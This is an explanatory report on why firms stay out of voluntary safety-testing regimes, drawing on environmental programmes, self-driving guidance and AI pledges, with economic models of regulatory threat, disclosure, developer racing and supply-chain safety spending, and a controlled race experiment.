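# Why some firms opt out of voluntary safety testing, and what follows

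## What voluntary safety testing is, and the ways a firm can stay out

On 18 July 2025 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, announced that it would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act, the EU law that the code helps firms to obey (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

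Meta could refuse because the code is a voluntary regime, meaning a programme of safety testing, safety reporting or pledges that no law obliges a firm to join. Governments, trade associations and standards bodies all run such programmes, which have been used longest in environmental policy. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, a survey of that field, Coglianese and Nash (2016) estimate that there are perhaps 200 government programmes in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. A firm that formally joins a programme is a participant, whether or not it later does what it promised. A firm that could join but does not is a holdout, and one that accepts only some parts is a partial participant.

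Governments like these programmes partly because an agency can often set one up without waiting for legislation. Firms have room to choose their own methods and usually get some reward for joining, such as public recognition, a product label, technical advice or lighter inspection.

Joining a voluntary code is optional, but the conduct it covers may still be required by law. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the EU code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. American guidance on self-driving vehicles is more fully voluntary, since a company can ignore it without breaking any rule or having to explain why. Firms' reasons for refusing probably differ between the two cases.

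### Who checks the firm

Coglianese and Nash sort programmes by who writes the rules, which can be a government alone, a government and firms in negotiation, or an industry alone. Who does the checking matters at least as much to anyone who wants to know whether a product is safe.

Nobody checks whether a firm keeps a plain pledge. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. President Trump called the one-page compact "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The compact provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, so it could become stronger, but until an evaluator reports, the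 public has to rely on what the companies say.

The model for a published safety self-assessment is the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. It invited developers of self-driving vehicles to describe how they handle twelve aspects of safety, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness and data recording. For each aspect, the developer states either that it considered the aspect during development or that the aspect does not apply to its product. The department does not approve the assessment, and a developer could complete it without publishing any test results.

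In a third-party audit, an outsider examines the firm against a written standard. Under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a registered auditor certifies that a site has a system for identifying its environmental effects, setting goals and correcting failures. The certificate covers only the management system, so a site can hold one and still pollute heavily. It also matters who pays the auditor. Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, cites a scale that ranks auditors from least to most credible: the firm's own staff, managers from its trade association, auditors the firm pays, and auditors it does not pay.

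Under a testing agreement with a government, a firm gives officials its product to test. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has typically tested frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, before their public release. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Government testers do not depend on the firm for their fees, but they answer to politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI (CAISI until 2026), were asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

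Real programmes mix these arrangements. For instance, a company that signs the EU code makes a pledge, and the European Commission monitors whether the company keeps it.

### Five ways of being out

The list of firms that have signed up to a programme is a poor guide to which firms carry its burdens. A firm can be out in any of these ways:

1. It never joins. Performance Track, the flagship voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of a pool of hundreds of thousands of facilities.
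2. It joins in part. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, as a signatory of the chapter on safety and security only, without the chapters on transparency and copyright.
3. It joins and does not perform. The EPA's own inspector general found that many Performance Track participants missed the commitments they had made, and that some broke more rules and released more toxic chemicals than the average for their sector.
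4. It leaves. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, the public index of self-driving developers' disclosures, names nine companies whose links are no longer active, Uber and Lyft among them.
5. It moves the product, or the product's legal label, beyond the programme's reach. Tesla told California that its "Full Self-Driving" software was driver assistance, a category that the federal self-assessment programme does not cover.

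Some entries on such a list are not refusals. A dead link in the index may mean that a company closed or sold its self-driving business, but the index doesn't include reasons.

Tesla's case depends on a scale of automation from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and accelerates but the driver must watch the road throughout, while at Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over. The federal guidance covers Levels 3 to 5 and leaves it to each company to determine its own product's level. In a December 2020 letter, Tesla told California officials that its software would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature even after full release, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). The level mattered in California because the duties attached to the higher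 levels are law there. If the state had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

The Level 2 label may nonetheless have been correct, because Tesla said that the features needed a fully attentive driver, as Level 2 requires. But its advertising gave another impression. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* announced a ruling that the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" is misleading. Tesla thus presented the same software to buyers as self-driving and to regulators as driver assistance, which a programme that lets firms classify themselves cannot easily prevent.

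Sometimes the firm does not make the decision. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep their September 2026 models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The companies had not confirmed this when Kelly wrote. By mid-October the administration had changed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which took the news from the Telegraph. During those weeks, a record showing only missed tests would have made the two companies look like firms that had chosen to opt out.

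### What pulls firms in, and what lets them stay out

Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. If a few chemical companies test their products and the public comes to trust the whole industry, the companies that tested nothing also benefit from that trust. In Prakash's account, the remedy depends on whether participants can keep a benefit to themselves. Everyone can enjoy a cleaner river, but only firms that have earned a logo or certificate can use it, which makes the good reputation it brings like a club's facilities, shared among members only. Some firms take part even without such a logo or certificate. Large chemical companies designed and promoted Responsible Care, their industry's voluntary code, because they expected to gain most of the goodwill, and they tolerated smaller companies' free riding.

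Holdouts also benefit if a voluntary regime keeps a law from being passed. Regulatory threat is how likely firms think a law is if the voluntary regime fails. Coglianese and Nash cite a model by the economists Segerson and Miceli in which a firm does more voluntarily as the threat grows. Firms may also try to reduce the threat by performing well enough that regulators put off binding rules. Using a voluntary regime to make a law less likely is called forestalling. It differs from federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, though the same companies often want both. Forestalling gives each firm a reason to want the regime to succeed but a weaker reason to contribute to it, because holdouts avoid the law too.

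Unlike a threat, a backstop is a legal power that already exists to compel firms that do not volunteer. American road-safety officials can order the recall of a defective self-driving system whether or not its maker ever published a self-assessment. In Europe the backstop became much stronger on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

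Some voluntary regimes don't last. A regime hardens when it becomes a legal duty, and collapses when it ends or continues in name only, with no legal duty to replace it. The US Department of Transportation argued against hardening in 2017, when it urged states not to write its guidance into their statutes because it feared conflicting rules. Project XL, in which the EPA relaxed certain rules for firms that promised superior environmental performance, collapsed, and the agency stopped taking proposals in 2003. Nobody can tell which course a pledge will take on the day it is signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the White House accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord contains one vague reference to future laws or regulations.

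Self-selection makes voluntary programmes hard to study. Firms that join already differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups is misleading and can make a programme look better or worse than it is. Firms that join environmental programmes tend to be larger and to release more toxic chemicals than firms that stay out, which makes a programme look worse. Other firms join to claim credit for cuts they have already made, which makes it look better. Coglianese and Nash cite one study of 33/50, an EPA programme on toxic chemicals, in which most of the reductions that others had credited to the programme came before it began.

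### The reasons firms give

Cost is an obvious reason to refuse, but sometimes a weak one. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates that a self-assessment takes 600 hours to prepare, or about fifteen weeks of one person's working time, which is little for a company that builds self-driving cars. Certification to ISO 14001 costs more because the firm must pay an outside auditor. Delay can be a bigger problem than cost. Firms in Project XL took more than 20 months on average to negotiate an agreement, and complained to the EPA about the delay.

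Concerns about secrecy and liability both arise because a test leaves a record. Competitors may learn from it how a product works. To address this, the Department of Transportation told developers to leave confidential business information out of their self-assessments, which made the documents less informative. A record of a fault may also reach a court. American firms wanted lawyer-client confidentiality for their ISO 14001 audits in case the auditors found something incriminating. Environmental groups opposed this and the EPA did not grant it.

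A firm may object to legal uncertainty, as Kaplan did, because it cannot tell what it has bound itself to or how a regulator will later interpret its promise. It may also doubt the tester's competence, independence or ability to keep secrets, and could cite the White House's dealings with CAISSI in support. Finally, it may say that its own tests are adequate. That may be true, but outsiders cannot judge unless the firm publishes the tests, which is often what the voluntary regime was meant to achieve.

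A firm's stated reason for refusing may not be its real motive, because firms choose their public reasons with regulators, customers and courts in mind. One refusal usually fits several explanations. Meta, for example, signed the White House accord fourteen months after it refused the EU code. Kaplan's objection about legal uncertainty could explain the difference, since the accord created no legal duty. A preference for promises that nobody enforces would explain it equally well.

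Firms' behavior where the supposed obstacle is larger or smaller is better evidence than any press statement. In March 2001 Japan had 6,261 sites with ISO 14001 certificates and Germany had 2,400, while the United States, with a much larger economy than either, had 1,420. The standard was the same everywhere and every site had to pay an auditor, so the price of certification does not easily explain the gap. Prakash attributes it to the EPA's refusal of confidentiality. The comparison supports the liability explanation, but the three countries differ in many other ways, and national totals cannot rule those out as causes.

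### Three questions, and the evidence on them

A government considering whether to rely on a voluntary regime most needs to know which firms join, whether the holdouts gain by staying out, and when such a regime collapses or becomes law.

Some kinds of evidence answer these questions better than others. Economists' models show what would follow if firms acted on certain assumptions about costs and threats, but not whether real firms do. In a controlled experiment, the researcher sets the threat or the reward and so can attribute a change in behaviour to it, but people playing for small sums are in a very different position from a board of directors. Statistical studies follow real firms, but those firms chose whether to join, and there is often no baseline from before the programme or comparable data for non-participants. Registers and programme records show who joined and sometimes how they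 performed, but seldom their reasons. Sales and share prices can show whether holdouts gained, if no other news moved them at the same time. Legal histories establish the order of events between a voluntary programme and a law, but only for a handful of cases, and much else was changing in each.

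## Economic models of who joins and what staying out pays

In the simplest economic model, a firm compares the cost of joining a voluntary regime with the expected cost of a law that might pass if the regime fails. If the law would cost the firm $10 million and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the firm should be willing to spend up to $3 million to prevent it.

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, built the standard regulatory-threat model on this comparison. As Segerson and Wu (2006) describe it, a regulator negotiates with one firm or an industry representative over how much the firm will cut its pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, had already shown that a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that suits both, but warned that free riding makes an agreement less likely when there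 are several firms. Unlike a single firm, a firm in an industry of ten doesn't know that its own decision will determine whether a law is passed, so it may prefer to let the others cut their pollution.

### Ten identical firms

Suppose an industry has ten identical firms. Joining a testing programme costs a firm 4, which it cannot get back. A proposed law would cost every firm 10, whether or not it had joined. The government will drop the law if at least six firms join and will pass it otherwise. An outcome is stable if no firm can lower its costs by changing its decision while the others keep theirs.

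| Firms that join | A joiner pays | If it left, it would pay | A holdout pays | If it joined, it would pay | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | – | – | No |

When six firms join, each pays 4 and the four holdouts pay nothing. Each member would rather be a holdout, but if it left, only five would remain and the law would then cost it 10. No holdout wants to join, because it would pay 4 for a result it already has. In a group of seven, one member could leave without triggering the law, so the group shrinks to six.

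It is also stable for no firm to join, because a firm that joined alone would pay 4 for the programme and then 10 for the law. With the same costs and under the same threat, the ten firms can therefore pay a total of either 24 or 100, depending on what each expects the others to do.

If the law has only a 0.3 probability of passing when fewer than six firms join, its expected cost to each firm falls to 3. Each of the six members pays 4, so any one of them does better by leaving. The remaining five then pay 4 each for a programme that no longer prevents the law, so they leave too. The group is stable only if the probability is at least 0.4.

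This collapse leaves the industry as a whole worse off. Ten firms with an expected cost of 3 each face a total of 30, while the six joiners would have paid a total of 24. A trade association could in principle save the regime by charging all ten firms 2.4 each and passing the money to the six that test. But a firm can also refuse to pay the association, unless membership offers something else it wants.

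The outcome depends heavily on the sharp cut-off at six. If each new participant instead lowered the probability of the law by ten percentage points, a firm that joined would pay 4 and save itself only 1, so nobody would join, even though each firm's joining would save the industry 10 in expected costs. Under a threat of legislation, firms join when they think their own decision could determine whether the law passes. If the law is certain to pass with fewer than six participants, and the costs are those above, a firm would join only if it put the chance of its decision being decisive at more than 40 per cent.

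A government can make every firm's decision matter by demanding that all ten join. This prevents free riding, but a single refusal then leads to legislation. Full membership may also be needed to satisfy the public. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

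### How many join, and whether they perform

In the example, the government picked the number six. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, derive the number from the firms' profits. In their model, a regulator caps an industry's total pollution and threatens to impose a tax high enough to enforce the cap if the firms exceed it. Firms that join share the necessary cuts equally, and holdouts cut nothing.

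One model has two firms. Each earns 100 − (10 − *e*)², where *e* is its emissions, so an unregulated firm emits 10 units and earns 100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. With a tax of 4 per unit, each firm would emit 8 units and earn 96 before tax and 64 after. If both firms join a voluntary agreement instead, each emits 8 units, pays no tax and earns 96. If only one joins, it has to cut its emissions to 6 units and earns 84, while the other still emits 10 and earns 100.

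The lone joiner stays in because it earns 84 by doing so and would earn only 64 under the tax. Full participation is unstable because either firm could raise its earnings from 96 to 100 by leaving.

The same reasoning applies with more firms. The only group size that both meets the cap and holds together is the smallest one whose members earn at least as much as they would under the tax. A member of any larger group can leave without triggering the tax, while members of any smaller group would rather pay it. Nobody joining is also stable if a firm that joined alone would earn no more than it would under the tax. This happens in the two-firm case when the cap tightens to 12 units, because a lone joiner would have to cut to 2 units and would earn 36, the same as under the tax.

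Dawson and Segerson suggest that firms would avoid this second outcome, since every firm does at least as well when the industry meets the cap. This seems a little optimistic, because identical firms have no obvious way of deciding which of them will hold out, and each would rather hold out than join. Real firms differ, and the largest may join because everyone knows the regime would fail without them, but a model of identical firms can't represent that.

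In this model, the joiners make up for the holdouts, so free riding does not increase pollution. It does make the cuts more expensive, because one firm cuts deeply while the other cuts nothing. Together the two firms earn 184 before tax under the agreement, compared with 192 if both had cut equally. Participants in safety testing cannot make up for holdouts in this way. If six of ten firms test twice as thoroughly, the other four firms' products are still untested, and their customers bear the risk.

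The model also assumes that firms which join keep their promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, drop that assumption. In their model, member firms would cheat if they could, so they pay an independent enforcer to monitor and punish them. Because of the extra cost, agreements form in fewer circumstances. Those that do form have more members, because more firms have to share the work before joining is better than paying the tax. Such an agreement can achieve the target more cheaply than the tax only if the enforcer is much better than the government at detecting violations or can punish them more severely.

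### Where the threat comes from

So far the probability of a law has been fixed, but firms can influence it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see these cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law. Organising takes time and money, so firms can prevent the law by cutting just enough pollution to make a campaign not worth the trouble.

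If organising is very expensive for consumers, they pose no threat and firms do nothing. If it is very cheap, firms may also do nothing, because keeping consumers out of politics would cost too much. Firms make a voluntary effort only when the cost of organising is between these extremes. A government that paid for consumers' campaigns could therefore reduce voluntary effort, and Maxwell and colleagues warn that both sides might be worse off.

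They also argue that consumers do not lose when firms forestall a law through voluntary cuts. Consumers could still have fought for a law, and the cuts would have given them a better starting point, so if they choose not to fight, they must prefer the voluntary outcome. The argument holds only if voluntary cuts raise the level of protection that a political fight would finally produce. A modest programme that convinces people the problem is solved can weaken the campaign for a law that would have served them better.

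In Glachant's (2003) *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, politics also determines the probability of legislation, through a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters. Here too, an agreement that raises overall welfare always emerges.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that programmes in which a government offers publicity and technical help may be weak tools, used when political opposition has made a tax impossible. In *Regulation* (2003), he gives the example of the Clinton administration, which proposed energy taxes in early 1993, abandoned them by June, and turned later that year to subsidies and voluntary programmes. He adds that firms which expect a friendly programme to follow a defeated law have more reason to fight the law and less reason to regulate themselves in the meantime.

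*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who hold that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat of regulation. Lyon's model conflicts with this view. In the threat models, firms act to stop a law that the government could pass, whereas in Lyon's model the government can't pass the law and is left with a voluntary programme. Lyon thinks that industry codes usually fit the threat models and that American government programmes usually fit the other case. A long list of participants doesn't show which case applies, since firms may join because they fear a law or because the programme requires little of them.

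### What buyers can infer from silence

Besides legal pressure, a holdout may face pressure from buyers who draw conclusions from its failure to publish safety results. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that this pressure can be strong enough to make almost every firm disclose.

Suppose that buyers would pay 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20 for a product, depending on how safe it is, and that there are ten firms, two at each level. Every firm knows its own level and can prove it at no cost. The argument then runs as follows:

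1. If all ten firms keep quiet, buyers pay the average, 60. The two firms at 100 do better by publishing.
2. Buyers now know that no silent firm is at 100, so they pay the average of the other eight, which is 50. The firms at 80 publish.
3. The average of the remaining six is 40, so the firms at 60 publish.
4. The average of the remaining four is 30, so the firms at 40 publish.
5. Only the firms at 20 are left, and buyers pay 20 to anyone who stays silent.

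Each time a firm publishes its results, buyers think worse of the firms that haven't. In the end, only the worst firms have nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers know as much as they would if the law required disclosure. This outcome requires that proof costs little, that buyers fully work out what silence implies, and that they know a silent firm has results to publish. If real markets worked this way, a government would hardly need a voluntary regime.

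Dye (1985) dropped the last of these conditions in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. The paper is about managers and investors, but its reasoning also applies to safety tests. Suppose that at each level one firm has tested its product and the other has not. Untested firms have no results to publish and can't prove that they have none. The tested firms at 100, 80 and 60 publish, while those at 40 and 20 stay silent and look untested. Buyers then face seven silent firms, five that never tested and two that are hiding bad results. Their products are worth about 51 on average, so the tested firm at 40 gains by staying silent, while the one at 60 would lose.

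Concealing results becomes less profitable as buyers come to believe that more firms have tested. If buyers knew that nine in ten firms had tested, the price of a silent firm's product would fall to about 34, and only firms at 20 would still conceal their results. A public list of which firms have run a test, without the results, could therefore push firms to publish them.

Requiring firms to publish any results they have can discourage testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In the example above, an untested firm has an equal chance of being at any of the five levels. Without the duty to publish, it gets 51 if it does nothing. If it tests, it can publish a good result and hide a bad one, which brings it about 69 on average, so a test is worth running at any cost below about 17. As more firms test, silence looks worse, and if testing is free,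 they all end up testing and publishing.

When the law requires firms to disclose test results, buyers assume that a silent firm hasn't tested and pay it the average, 60. A firm that tests also gets 60 on average, since it can't hide bad results, but it has to pay for the test, so firms choose not to test.

A firm that expects to have to hand over whatever it finds may decide not to test, which is directly relevant to the liability objection to voluntary programmes. A law that requires both testing and publication avoids this problem. The problem is also smaller where firms have other reasons to test, such as finding faults early enough to fix them.

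### Reasons to join when no law is coming

Videras and Alberini (2000), in *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, list four reasons why firms might join such a programme: to forestall a law, to attract customers who prefer cleaner products, to get gentler treatment from the regulator, or to gain an advantage over competitors. They describe a model by Arora and Gangopadhyay in which customers differ in how much they will pay for environmental quality. One firm does more than the law requires to win the wealthier customers, and its rival can keep serving the rest, so both the firm that joins and the one that stays out can profit from their choices. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, add that participants may save money by sharing information and innovations with each other.

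A benefit reserved for participants, such as the use of a logo, makes a regime less dependent on the threat of a law. If the logo is worth 2 to each of the ten firms in the earlier example, joining costs a net 2 instead of 4. The group of six then stays together even if the probability of the law is only 0.3, because leaving would cost 3. If the logo were worth more than 4, every firm would join without any threat.

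The logo keeps its value only if participants do what it implies. A firm that can use it without paying for the tests still gains 2, but once buyers notice, the logo is worth less to everyone. In *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020), joining brings a firm fewer inspections and some public goodwill, but also more scrutiny for greenwashing, meaning claiming to be cleaner than it is. The risk of exposure rises quickly with pollution. Joining leads a firm to pollute less if its pollution is above a certain level, where this risk outweighs the goodwill, and to pollute more if it is below that level. Only firms fairly near that level profit from joining, so those that stay out include both the cleanest and the dirtiest. Closer scrutiny lowers the level, so fewer participants free ride.

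A firm may also do more than the law requires because it wants a stricter law. Lyon's article in *Regulation* describes how DuPont, the largest producer of the refrigerants known as CFCs, volunteered in 1988 to stop making them by 1999. At the time, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required only a 50 per cent cut by that date. DuPont's patents had expired long before and its profit margins on CFCs were low, but it had a substantial lead in substitutes. Its promise suggested to regulators that ending production was affordable, and by June 1990 governments had amended the treaty to phase out CFCs by 2000, a change that benefited DuPont more than any other company.

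In the threat models, every firm loses from a law. In the CFC case, the law raised rivals' costs by more than DuPont's, so DuPont's voluntary action helped bring it about. A company that is already good at safety testing could have the same motive for publicising its tests. Its rivals would then have a reason to stay out that has little to do with the cost of joining, because their participation would help show that every firm can afford to comply with a law requiring the tests.

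### Pledges and races among AI developers

Formal work on voluntary commitments in AI goes back to *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022), which models developers racing to dominate a market. A developer can skip safety precautions to move faster, at the risk of a disaster, and over time developers copy whichever behaviour has been most successful. If an authority punishes every developer that takes risks, it also slows development when the danger is small and society would benefit from speed. Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and punishing only those that sign and then break it. In every version of their short-term race, this leads to socially beneficial outcomes.

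The result depends on other developers or an institution punishing broken pledges. A pledge that nobody checks, like the White House accord in its present form, doesn't meet that condition. McEvoy and Stranlund's point about the cost of enforcement applies here too, since someone must check whether signatories have skipped their precautions.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether developers would hold back without outside punishment. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of full speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means keeping level with safety research. A firm's profit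 rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate of disaster, the effective hazard. They consider strategies that depend only on the current position of the two firms and of safety research:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not. This cut-off is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race together.
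- If the hazard lies between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not. This higher cut-off is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 times its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 times by slowing down until the rival catches up. So it races, although at the same hazard two firms that were level would both prefer to pace. The ten firms that all decline to join are in a similar trap, since each does better by staying out as long as the others do.

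The two models differ in how much harm one holdout can do. In the earlier example, six firms out of ten are enough to stop the law. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the firm that is further ahead, so a single firm racing at the frontier cancels the benefit of the other's restraint. A firm that is well behind adds no danger until it catches up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm building a more capable model and deploying it, which is when its rival finds out. During the delay a firm can race unseen and build a lead. If the hazard never rises above the higher cut-off but is large enough to make pacing worthwhile, pacing survives only when the delay is short. If the effective hazard is at or above that cut-off, pacing can survive any delay, but with a delay racing is always a possible outcome too. This suggests that outside testing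 of unreleased models could be useful for more than finding faults. If rivals learned from it how capable each other's models were, they would have less reason to suspect a secret race.

The model leaves out harm to the public that the firms do not bear. Including it would make pacing easier to sustain. The model also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can slow down but cannot spend more on safety.

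### Safety spending along the supply chain

Two other papers treat safety as something firms buy. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two share the revenue, which rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

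With the paper's simplest numbers and an even split of revenue, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. A law requiring the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver at least 0.49 would make the product less safe, even though it already exceeds that minimum. The developer could add nothing, knowing that the specialist would have to reach 0.49 by itself. Safety would fall from 0.50 to 0.49, the developer's profit would rise from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit would almost disappear. On the same formulas, minimums below 0.375 change nothing, but any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and one just above 0.375 makes the product almost a quarter less safe.

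A developer that would profit from a law has no reason to volunteer for testing to forestall it. Models in which firms volunteer to avoid a threatened law assume that the law would cost every firm something, and that assumption fails when the burden falls on someone else in the supply chain.

Rules for both firms can work much better. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by adding less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

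*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain, in which several competing companies use one developer's model, and finds no backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues assuming quadratic costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Bargaining is probably not the reason, because Laufer and colleagues do include a bargain over revenue, and they prove that some weak rule backfires for any fixed split that gives both firms a share.

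The two papers' formulas suggest a more specific cause. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, so if the developer does less, the product is less safe and both lose revenue. This gives the developer a reason to invest, and a legal minimum for the specialist weakens that reason. In Tsoy's model, extra safety is worth less the more there already is, so each downstream company tops up to a fixed target, *k*ₘ. If the developer's work contributes *x*, the company adds *k*ₘ − *x*, or nothing if the developer has already reached the target. Because the company does this without a law, a minimum below its target changes nothing. Watching what companies do when a developer releases a safer model could show which description is more accurate. If they cut their own safety work by about as much as the model has improved,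 weak rules for them are unlikely to backfire.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the downstream companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. The developer may invest too little, since it cannot charge its customers for the full benefit. Strict minimum standards raise spending on safety but may drive the developer out of the market. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, competition tempts firms to race. The difference comes from who suffers when something goes wrong. Tsoy considers everyday failures that each company pays for itself, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Fudenberg and Koh consider a disaster that ends both firms' profits whichever of them caused it, so a careful firm gains no advantage over a careless one.

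## Controlled experiments on racing, silence and pledges

Models of racing assume that firms choose their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked at what people do when their own money depends on their choices. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one anonymous rival. The instructions described a contest for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI.

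### A race between two players

In each round, both players simultaneously choose either a safe move, which takes their company 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which takes it 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earns 1.4 points more in that round than a safe one, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average length is nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players share them.

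Only players who win or tie risk losing what they earned in the race. Their chance of losing all of it is the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With the 60 per cent cap, a winner who played unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

After nine rounds, a player who always chose the unsafe move has taken 13.5 steps and one who always played safe has taken 9. A much smaller lead wins the same prize, since a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, by 9.5 steps to 9. The table shows what the faster player, or each player in a tie, would earn on average in a race of exactly nine rounds.

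| Moves over nine rounds | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe against a rival who always plays safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Even with the 90 per cent cap, a single unsafe move against a safe rival raises a player's average earnings from 59 points to 99, because it wins the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk. One extra unsafe move also raises earnings against a rival who takes more risks. If the rival makes four unsafe moves, a player who makes five earns 57 points on average, while one who makes four earns 38. Each player therefore has a reason to take slightly more risk than the other.

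### What moved people's choices

After the first round, people chose the unsafe move 58 per cent of the time on average. They played no more safely with the 90 per cent cap than with the 60 per cent cap (the unsafe shares were 56.4 and 55.8 per cent), although Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction in advance that they would. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict their play.

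The unsafe share was higher with the 10 per cent cap, at 64 per cent, but the researchers added this version later, with a different mix of players. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players analysed, compared with 24 of 105 for the 60 per cent cap. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the cap made no statistically significant difference.

The rival's last move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player who chose the unsafe move half the time after a safe move would therefore choose it about 70 per cent of the time after an unsafe one. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm may hold back only as long as its competitor does.

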